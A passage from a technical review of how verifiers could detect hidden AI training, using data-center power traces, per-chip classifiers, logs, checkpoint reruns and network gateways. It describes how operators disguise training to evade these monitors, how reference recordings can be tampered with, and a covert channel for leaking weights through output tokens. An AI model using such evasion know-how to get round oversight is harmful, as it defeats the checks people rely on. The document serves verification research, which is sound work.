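Ordinary logs don't meet these requirements. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and Meta records the result every few seconds. The verifier therefore needs its own instrument, but a modest one will do. Utility recorders of the kind Cheerla describes report 30 or 60 times per second, which is more than enough.

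### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows exactly how the tracker works, and they simulated eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings. Seven kinds hid a large share of runs from the simple single-frequency tests, but the tracker still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings. One of the kinds it always caught was a form of power smoothing, which suggests that partial smoothing leaves enough of the rhythm for the tracker to follow. It is unclear whether that holds for a site as smooth as the one Meta describes.

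Two of the three exceptions belong to a method that hid at most 24% of the five-minute observations and made training take more than two and a half times as long. The third hid 55% without reducing speed, and a variant of it hid 73%. Both keep the chips fully busy, but the model learns less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues measured this loss by training a small language model with 30 million parameters on one chip. To reach the same prediction error as honest training, the original method needed 267% more computing and the variant needed 93% more. Retuning the training settings only reduced the 93% to 81%.

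A frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the researchers also simulated 200 day-long runs for each version. For every five-minute observation, they calculated p, the share of honest observations that would score at least as high, and converted it into an evidence value, 1/(2√p). The verifier multiplies these values together through the day and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An observation that only 1% of honest ones would match has a value of 5, so five in a row at the start of the day would trigger an alarm. An observation in the middle of the honest range has a value of about 0.7, which lowers the product. Three of 2,000 simulated honest days ended in a false alarm.

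| | Costlier method | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute observations hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would probably not catch many of the remaining 13%, because nearly all of those runs produce observations too similar to honest ones for evidence to build up over time.

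Hiding a frontier run would double or nearly quadruple its computing bill, for about a one-in-eight chance of escaping notice on the first day. Kimpson and colleagues call this expensive, and for a company competing on cost it is. A government might still consider it worthwhile. A factor of two to four is also far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want, and it is uncertain because the test model was more than 2,000 times smaller than LLaMA-3 70B.

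### Rhythm without training

An alarm from the tracker means that the site's power has a steady, slowly drifting rhythm, which computing other than training can also cause. Kimpson and colleagues built three stronger classifiers that combine several features of the power trace, and all three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on five loads that involve no training, including an ordinary non-AI program with a similar cycle, an inference service whose requests arrive at regular intervals, and the control loop that regulates a chip's own power. All three classifiers flagged each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. Scientific simulations can have a similar rhythm, as a later section discusses.

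A more sensitive meter would not solve this, because two jobs with the same power schedule produce the same readings. Gravitational-wave astronomers have a similar problem and keep lists of the frequencies at which their own instruments produce noise. A verifier could keep such a list for each facility, but would need access to the hardware to compile it and would then miss any training signal at a listed frequency.

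The tracker will also detect any fine-tuning or small training run that an agreement permits, but it can't measure the size of those jobs. Estimating their size requires the site's total energy use, which gives only a loose upper limit on hidden computing when the operator is trying to deceive.

All the detection rates above come from simulated power, and the simulated inference is less well supported than the simulated training. Xie and colleagues analyzed recordings published by Vercellino and colleagues, and their results fit the simulation poorly. Training steps came every 10 to 13 seconds, far slower than any rhythm the tracker looks for. Inference had a faint rhythm with a period of about 0.75 seconds, which is inside the tracker's range. These were recordings of single servers, though, and the rhythms of many independent servers would mostly cancel out. A verifier can also use longer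 slices to search for slower rhythms. Still, a threshold calibrated on the simulated inference might produce more false alarms at a real site than the intended 1%.

Other simplifications could make an unsmoothed run harder to find in the simulations than in practice. For example, the simulated drop in power during communication is 30%, well below the 80 to 95% that *EasyRider* gives for large modern clusters. Only recordings from real sites can show which effect is larger, and operators rarely publish them. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave electrically and found no model of a specific facility that had passed a test against a new measured disturbance. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their work with an external meter on a real multi-chip training run, but they don't yet have the hardware.

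## Classifying the work on a single chip

A site's power meter measures the combined power use of everything behind it, so a verifier sees one large job mixed with many small ones. Measuring a single chip avoids this. Two 2026 studies did so, and each built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings which measurements go with training, inference or other computing. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around one chip's power cables.

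### Building a classifier

Researchers first record jobs whose type they already know. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The 867 training runs included small image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion weights, and 421 attempts to disguise training as something else. Most of the 352 inference runs were language models answering prompts. The other 185 runs covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari logged nine readings every second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, and the data moving to and from the host computer.

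The next step is to turn each recording into features, numbers that summarize a short stretch of it. Rahman and Tajdari cut their recordings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each window. Ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each reading, make up 117 of them. Most of the others describe change: how well the power draw at one moment predicts the draw five seconds later, whether power repeats in a cycle, how much of the window the chip spends idle, and how quickly memory use climbs and levels off.

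Change over time matters because a single snapshot is a poor way to tell training from inference. One simple test compares how much arithmetic a chip does with how much data it moves from memory. When Rahman and Tajdari tried this with 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training, and some prefill set-ups matched training almost exactly. One reading per second is too slow to follow training steps that last about a second, so the classifier has to work from slower patterns.

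Both studies then used the features to fit a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features (such as whether power varies by more than a tenth of its average) and ends in a label. Each tree learns from a different random portion of the data, and the share of trees that output "training" serves as the probability that the chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari's forest of 400 trees reached 98.2% accuracy. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8%, so much of the information lies in combinations of features.

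Both classifiers first decide whether a job is AI and then, if it is, whether it is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari exclude the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed from the second stage. Otherwise the forest might memorize that a particular chip drawing a particular wattage was training, and an operator could fool it by imitating the levels of a permitted job.

Finally, Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on recordings it had not learned from. Neighboring windows of one run look much alike, so they put each run entirely in either the learning set or the test set. The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy with a 3.06% false-alarm rate, which would produce many false alarms across a large fleet of chips. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows. But the classifier could have learned from another run of the same job, so the accuracy figures apply to new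 recordings of familiar jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari ran stricter tests by leaving chips or jobs out of the data the classifier learned from, since it will meet unfamiliar ones in the field. When they left out one chip model at a time, the classifier scored 100% on eight of the nine models and above 99% on the B200. Those scores probably overstate its accuracy in the field, because it had still learned from the same kinds of job on the other eight chips. Learning from a variety of chips clearly matters, though, since classifiers that learned from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips. When they instead left out one undisguised job at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

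### Five rounds of hiding and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, and then added the new examples to the data it learned from. They ended up with 20 families of concealment. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a family, it caught that family 100% of the time.

In practice, a verifier would have examples only of the methods it had already thought of or caught. The more relevant number is therefore the detection rate for a family of methods when the classifier has been trained only on the other families.

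| Concealment | Classifier that had learned only from undisguised jobs | Hardened classifier, family not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Round 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Round 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Round 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4, several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Round 5, operator knows the classifier's internals | Not tested | 43–87% |

Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families in the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two families from the fifth round included. The worst result matters more than the average because an operator would not pick a method at random. The most successful family evaded detection about 41% of the time without inside knowledge.

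In the fifth round, the operator could study how the previous classifier worked, and it evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Between states, an operator could get this knowledge without theft, because a government will probably want to examine a classifier before agreeing to be judged by it. Rahman and Tajdari leave more rounds like this to future work, to find out whether an informed operator can always evade detection and how much speed it loses by doing so.

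Training that used several chips was much easier to catch, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips. But the only traffic their nine readings measure is between a chip and its host computer, so any sign of traffic on the direct links between chips must have reached the classifier indirectly, for instance through power draw. The largest machines they tested had eight chips in one server. They expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive, which is plausible but untested.

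The data set is weaker on permitted jobs, which include no inference service with many simultaneous users. The listed training jobs also include no reinforcement learning, which a later section discusses. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times per second in 405 serving runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs. When a server handled a fixed number of requests at a time, the requests tended to start and finish together, so its power draw followed a repeating pattern with each new batch. A classifier that relies partly on regular cycles might mistake this pattern for training. Real traffic arrives less evenly, which should weaken the pattern.

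### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used only one of the nine signals, measured in a way that the operator's software cannot alter. Their probe is a coil that clamps around the cables feeding an NVIDIA H200 and picks up the magnetic field of the current. Each recording lasted five seconds, at ten million readings per second. They recorded 17 language models, with between 4 and 21 billion weights, doing inference and three forms of training, and repeated each combination ten times. They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI job ten times each, for a total of 930 recordings.

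The classifier used 30 features of each recording, none of which depends on the current's overall strength. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations divide between low and high frequencies, and eight describe the rhythm of busy and quiet periods. The classifier was correct 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been correct 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

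The weight update explains much of this result. During the update, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its current drops and fluctuates more slowly than in the forward and backward passes. Nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second. The classifier was still 95% accurate when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use a much cheaper recorder.

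They then recorded 680 disguised training runs, using four kinds of concealment on all 17 models. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals that account for differences in results between models.

| What the classifier had learned from | Three easier kinds | Hardest kind | Hardest kind with an added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised jobs only | 74–100% | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Undisguised jobs and the other three kinds | 99–100% | 48–88% | 98–100% |
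| All four kinds, tested on unfamiliar models | 100% | 86–100% | 100% |

The classifier handled new models better than new kinds of concealment. In both studies, the hardest kind to catch involved adapter training. Adapter training changes few weights, so the update is brief and barely affects features calculated over a whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for the short, deep drop in current that an update leaves, and relabels the recording as training if it finds one.

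The rule works well, but its 98% is weaker evidence than the 99% for the easier kinds. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing how this method of concealment behaved, so the result doesn't show much about how well it would work on new methods. They also set its threshold so that it would raise no new false alarms on their existing recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did raise new false alarms.

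Gargiulo and Kulp, unlike Rahman and Tajdari, measured how much hiding training slows it down. On the four models for which they give figures, concealment reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The method that was hardest to detect reduced speed by 34 to 69% and also limited what the model could learn, because most of its weights stayed fixed. As with hiding from a site's power meter, these drawbacks would deter a company more than a government.

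Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster signal makes this kind of hiding harder than with the chip's own readings. Comparing the detection rates can't show whether they are right, because Rahman and Tajdari's operator had studied the classifier, while the operator Gargiulo and Kulp simulated had not. An operator who tuned a disguise to the probe might evade detection more often than their simulated one did.

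### Moving the classifier to new recordings

Kimpson later tested the probe method on new recordings and got much less reliable results. Kimpson first applied a similar procedure, with 25 features and 200,000 readings per second, to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and got 91% accuracy instead of 97%. The slower recording alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gargiulo and Kulp had found that slower recording reduced accuracy only slightly.

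Kimpson then applied the resulting classifiers to recordings of a small model on another H200 set-up. One classifier, trained only on undisguised jobs, caught all the ordinary training and flagged 2.4% of the prefill windows as training, but it missed every window of one of the three hidden training runs. The other, which was also trained on examples of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised training, caught all three hidden runs but flagged every prefill window as training.

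Neither result was predictable from the scores on the original data. Kimpson built a third classifier to the published design, using 300 new recordings from the same chip and probe as the later test. It scored well on those recordings, but then caught only 0.6% of the windows in the difficult hidden run and flagged all the prefill. Kimpson's test recordings come from one small model with 168 million weights, and the prefill comes from a single run, so the percentages would vary elsewhere. The problem is probably general, because a classifier may fail on kinds of permitted jobs that were missing from its examples, and real data centers run many more kinds than any study has recorded.

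The inference recordings had a related gap, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference jobs only read prompts and never generated text. Reading prompts, or prefill, is the part of inference that most resembles training, so in that respect the comparison was hard. But their 97% doesn't cover decode, the part that generates text. Kimpson tested decode, and neither classifier built on Gargiulo and Kulp's data flagged any of it.

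A verifier can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing a chip's signal with recordings of the work its operator has declared, because this doesn't require examples of every way to disguise a workload.

### Trusting the readings

Every recent NVIDIA chip provides nine readings of its own operation, and polling them does not measurably slow the chip. They reveal fairly little confidential information about the operator, since none includes weights, training data or user text. They are also accurate enough when nobody interferes with them. Vercellino and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of about 5% error for the power reading.

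An operator who owns the machine could send false readings, for instance by replaying a recording of honest inference while the chip trains. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it receives would be ordinary. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three hardware protections. The monitoring program has to read the counters through a channel the operator cannot alter, the chip has to sign the readings and guard against replays, and the machine has to prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program and classifier. A cloud company that monitors its customers needs much less protection, since a customer who rents a chip doesn't control the host system.

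Gargiulo and Kulp's probe needs none of those protections, because the current in a cable has to follow the chip's real activity. An operator could change the signal only by changing the computation, which would slow it down. The verifier must instead be able to trust its own installation, so someone has to fit the probe, protect it from tampering and probably remain on site. Kimpson points out that the probe also misses some current, because a chip on a plug-in card draws part of its power through the slot.

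Scale is a bigger obstacle, because one probe per chip would mean about 83,000 probes for the Meta cluster described earlier. In their study of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow such close access, and that meters will measure a rack or a whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one H200, so it is unknown how well their classifier would work on another H200, let alone a chip from another manufacturer.

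A fast probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights and even reconstruct users' text. An operator could reasonably object to a foreign inspector recording such signals all day. Since classification is nearly as accurate with slower recordings, the verifier could offer to discard the high-frequency detail, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether that would protect the secrets.

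Using both methods makes cheating harder than using either alone. A forged reading would have to match the current that the verifier measures, and the outside measurement can detect activity that the chip's readings omit. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power reading with a smart plug's reading at the wall during 49 jobs on a desktop computer. In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer added 68 to 80 watts. Under some kinds of concealment, it added 180 to 230 watts, which the chip's readings omitted. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for signs of activity in the timing of test computations, for cases where the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host.

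### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that operators can never fully hide training, whatever the classifier. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can shift that energy around or train less, but cannot get rid of it without giving up the weight update. They expect energy to become a more important clue as operators learn to defeat the others.

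The argument is right about arithmetic, but energy use depends only loosely on the amount of arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operation in a modern chip's general-purpose units uses about 18 times as much energy as one in its specialized matrix units, and that fetching data from main memory also uses a lot of energy. In its measurements of training and inference on A100 chips, energy use per chip differed by up to 6.6 times between runs that took nearly the same time.

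Inference also has no standard amount of energy per token to compare with training. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran a model with about a billion weights on an H200, in batches of 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each. The chip used 7.46 joules per generated token when answers were 10 tokens long and 0.72 joules when they were 512 tokens long, because the energy used to read the prompts was spread over more output. Serving more users at once has an even larger effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256.

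A threefold difference is small beside variations of that size, and training may even use less energy per token than inference that generates long answers. The batch with short answers used about 1,190 joules, almost all of it to read some 65,000 prompt tokens, or roughly 0.02 joules per token. Lengthening the answers added about 4,740 joules for 8,000 more tokens, or roughly 0.6 joules each, so generating a token took about 30 times as much energy as reading one. If training takes three times as much energy per token as reading, it would use about 0.05 joules per token, less than a tenth of the energy used to generate one.

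So the threefold figure compares training with prefill. Generation is unusually inefficient for such a small model in small batches, and the gap would be narrower on a busy server. But *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) also found that generation used most of the energy on an A100, at about 1.7 joules for each additional token.

A verifier with only a power meter could not use even a reliable threefold gap in energy per token, because the meter doesn't measure the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that once a chip reaches its power limit, in both fine-tuning and serving, extra work takes more time rather than more power. An H100 running at its 700-watt limit uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, whether it reads 30 million tokens for inference or trains on 10 million. An operator could therefore train on the chip but report inference, and the energy use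 would match the report. Vercellino and colleagues expect live services to draw less than the limit and batch inference to run close to it, so an operator could plausibly claim that a chip at full power was running batch inference to generate synthetic data.

Counting operations instead of tokens has the same problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the operator controls how much energy each operation uses, so a power reading alone leaves the amount of computing uncertain.

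Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not depend on the threefold gap in any simple way. The stage that separates training from inference never receives the absolute power level. They found that cumulative-energy features, added in the third round, helped against the hardest disguises, but this is evidence about patterns in 30-second windows, not energy per token.

The argument becomes useful again once the verifier can count the tokens. If the operator has to hand over the prompts and answers it says a chip processed, and the verifier can rerun a sample on the same kind of chip, the verifier can work out how much time and energy the declared work should have taken. In the example above, a chip that trained on 10 million tokens would have had no time left to read the 30 million in the declaration. The operator would still have to do that work on another chip.

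## Checking declared work against logs, code and recorded signals

A verifier needs evidence to check an operator's claim that a chip spent an hour reading 30 million tokens. Data centers already keep many records for billing and maintenance, so an honest operator can share them with little extra work. The main weakness of these records is that the operator usually writes them.

### Records a data center already keeps

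A job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs on a shared cluster. Its log typically lists who submitted each job, how many machines it used, when it started and stopped, and often the command that launched it. The machine count and run time together show a job's total size, which short power readings can't show. But users choose their own job names, and whoever administers the cluster can edit the log.

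Software gives a better idea of what a job does. Developers usually package a program and its libraries in a container image, a file that runs the same way on any suitable machine. An image that holds only a serving program, with no code for updating weights, points to inference. An image with a general library such as PyTorch proves little, because developers use it for both training and inference. Source code is the most direct evidence because it shows whether a program computes gradients and changes the weights, but it doesn't show whether anyone ran the program.

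| Record | What it shows about the job | Who can alter it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip counts | How many chips it could use, and for how long | The cloud company, but hardly the customer | The customer's identity and scale |
| Scheduler logs | Size, timing, user, often the launch command | Whoever administers the cluster | Staff, project names, pace of research |
| Libraries and container images | Which tools the job had available | Whoever builds the image | The software set-up, sometimes private code |
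| Source code, data and settings | Whether the program trains a model, and on what | Whoever writes it | Most of a developer's trade secrets |

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company holds records that the developer can't access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies already knew, based partly on interviews with six of them. They recorded which hardware each customer had and for how many hours, and they tracked power use and traffic between machines. Some also logged how busy each chip was. The companies deliberately did not retain or inspect customers' code and data.

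A cloud company can decide some cases from chip-hours alone. A customer who rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, so no workload on those chips could have crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. For customers with enough chips to cross the threshold, Heim and colleagues proposed that the cloud company collect a declaration of the work, compare it with an automatic classification of the recorded signals, and investigate when the classification is uncertain.

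Cloud companies don't seem to have learned much more about the jobs themselves since then. *Detecting Anomalies in Machine Learning Infrastructure via Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) explains that virtualization, the software layer that separates customers on shared hardware, leaves operators with little insight into what those customers run. Its tool uses only hardware signals. Confidential computing, a protected mode in recent chips, might help by letting a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated this use in production. A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including chip suppliers that one side does not trust.

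A cloud company's records are useful evidence because the company and its customer are separate parties. But many leading developers own their data centers, and a verifier facing another state has to assume that the government controls the developer, the cloud company and the logs. In either case, one party controls all the records and can make them agree with one another. Schemes designed for states therefore make the operator commit to a record before it knows which part the verifier will check.

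### Saved weights and training records

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this scheme, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the data. Anyone who later receives the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash.

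The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in training order, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it repeats the training steps from the earlier checkpoint and checks that the result is close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic build up over many steps.

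The reruns would happen on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn whether the transcript is accurate and whether the run followed the rules, without seeing the weights or the data. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning samples in the same way to check a registry of all activity on a data center's chips.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose an operator has *C* chips and uses *N* of them for a forbidden run. If each chip saves weights *f* times a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence after *t* days is

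*q* = (*N*/*C*) × (1 − e^(−*ft*)),

and the chance that *s* inspected chips all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*s*. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days needs at least 3,800 H100 chips. If the operator owns 100,000, *q* is about 3.6%, and inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run. For the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty, the same formula gives about 630 chips a month. Weights saved before a run passes the limit prove nothing, so these figures apply to a run that goes on to about twice the limit.

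Shavit also estimated that, with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this work, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

The transcript is the weak point, because an operator might fabricate one that ends in the right weights but hides how it trained the model. A government might spend more on the fabrication than on the training itself. Shavit's scheme adapts a technique called proof of learning, and researchers had already found ways to fool early versions of that technique. One defense is to require the operator to commit to the data and settings before the run starts, when it can't yet know what weights the chips will save. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, because much of the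 training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem.

The scheme is meant to help identify training, but its logging software would also have to detect when a chip is training a model. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish training from climate modeling or other exempt work. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to run without the logging, and the guarantee would cover only the others. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

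### Repeating declared inference

An inference job needs a much smaller transcript, containing the model, prompts, answers and settings. The verifier reruns a sample of the prompts on the declared model and compares the answers. If the operator used another model, or filled the log with made-up answers that took little compute while the chips trained, the answers should not match.

The comparison is strict only if repeating an inference gives the same result, and AI chips have a reputation for small random differences. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, a post on the research forum LessWrong, reports tests of dozens of set-ups in which nearly all results matched to the last bit as long as the settings stayed fixed. Changing the set-up changed the results in consistent ways, so an operator has to declare details such as the chip type, the software version and which requests the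 chip processed together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that keeps results from depending on which requests share a batch, apparently with little loss of speed.

A rerun can't show whether the log is complete, so the verifier also needs a record of the data entering and leaving the data center. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that all of this traffic would pass through. The gateway overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, sends the data on a fixed schedule, and computes hashes of the content. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and require the operator to supply the matching content for a rerun on secured machines. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive splitters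 in the optical fiber give each side a copy of what the other's device sends out.

Checking a random sample of records keeps the verifier's workload manageable. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand, however large the data center is.

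*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a manifest in which the operator states which job each stretch of traffic belongs to. Each side supplies its own computer for the reruns, and a verdict leaves the site only if both computers agree. An operator that can't produce the content behind a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the two computers disagree, the cause could be a false declaration or a fault. Deterrence weakens if the operator can always blame a malfunction, but an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating these cases and doesn't specify what it should be.

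Gateways at the boundary make it harder to get a secretly trained model out, though they don't directly prevent the training. So far they don't make it hard enough. As long as a rerun has to tolerate small deviations, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of its answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exact reproducibility to close most of this gap. An operator could also use the secret model on site, although its answers would not match a rerun on the declared model.

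Tapping the links between chips would capture a training run's gradients directly, but those links carry far more data than the links at the boundary. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, while internal taps would probably have to be phased in. Baker and colleagues say that using such traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem.

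The prototypes so far are mostly software. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in Python, but the simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a typical data center link. However, they point to existing equipment that handles similar tasks at full speed. *Fides* is an open-source software testbed for a tap that covers only inference. According to the project's description, Amodo Design, a hardware firm prototyping the approach, counted 17 engineering workstreams that the approach needs and graded only four as active.

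### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

A rerun checks the work the operator declared, but the verifier must also find out whether the chip did anything else. One way to do this is to record the chip's signal during the declared work and raise an alarm whenever the signal later departs from those recordings. Scher and Thiergart proposed this method, and Kimpson's November 2026 test of it appears to be the first to use a signal measured outside the chip.

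Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip over 62 runs, which included permitted work, ordinary training, five ways of disguising training, and non-AI programs. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the data at random points, to under an hour of recordings of the declared work (decode, prefill and idling). These recordings included no training of any kind. An unusual five-second window of current gets a high score because it takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of decode and idling.

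The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the five disguises. On a separate test day it mistakenly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference that day, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

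The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of declared work, and the only false alarm came during that idle time. The test included less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but that period was too short to rule out up to six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

Kimpson measured the 99.9% on recordings made while the method was still in development. All the hidden episodes used the same kind of disguise, and none of the five disguises was tuned to defeat this detector. The recordings also omit the disguise that worked best against the chip classifiers described earlier. The margin was also thin. The hardest disguised runs scored at least 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629, and the threshold moved between 0.545 and 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it.

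For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to examples of training from the same chip. It also caught all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the half hour of decode. Its alarms are more specific, however. During ordinary non-AI programs, the declared-work monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. The monitor also flagged every window of a training run that discarded each weight update, although no model had learned anything. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which lead inspectors to investigate but don't establish a violation.

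The method therefore fits an agreement under which operators declare everything they run and any undeclared work is a breach in itself. The list of declared work could become long. Kimpson declared three kinds of work for one small model, but a company that serves dozens of models under changing demand would have to record every kind it runs. Nobody has measured how this would change the method's cost or accuracy.

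### When the recordings are wrong

The operator controls the chip while inspectors record its declared work, so these reference recordings are an obvious target for tampering. They can also be wrong by accident, for example if inspectors forget to record one kind of work. Kimpson deliberately altered reference recordings to test whether a verifier would notice.

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Would a test with ordinary training reveal the problem? |
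|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | No problem to reveal |
| Decode only, for both the model and the threshold | Flagged, but so is almost everything else | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | The constant alarms already do |
| Decode only for the model, decode and idling for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Yes, the monitor flags only 0.17% of it |
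| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Hardest disguised run missed entirely | Fewer flags than before | No, the monitor still flags over 99.6% of it |
| Training makes up 7% of the model's recordings | Ordinary fine-tuning missed entirely | No increase in flags | Yes, if the test uses fine-tuning |

If a kind of work is missing from both the model's recordings and the threshold recordings, the monitor treats it as undeclared and raises constant alarms, so the inspectors know that something is missing. They get no such warning if the work is missing only from the model's recordings. For example, a model that was not trained on idling gives it a very high score. If the threshold recordings include idling, the threshold has to let most of them pass, so it rises above the scores of AI training. The monitor then misses all AI training but appears to work normally.

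Training mixed into the recordings has a similar effect. Kimpson's threshold recordings lasted about 28 minutes, and adding 90 seconds of training was enough to hide the hardest of the disguised runs. Inspectors therefore have to make sure the operator can't train while they record. Kimpson notes that nuclear arms inspectors have the same difficulty, because they must establish that a reference item is genuine before comparing warheads with it. The recordings should also cover several days. In Kimpson's tests, a reference taken from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of that run.

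A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, so Kimpson recommends testing it with work that the verifier knows to be training. This test would immediately expose the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, but not a threshold that a little hidden training had raised. Ordinary training differs so much from the declared work that it would still exceed the higher threshold, while well-disguised training would fall below it. The verifier can fit the monitor without examples of disguised training, but to find this fault it needs test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

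## Estimating how much training could stay hidden

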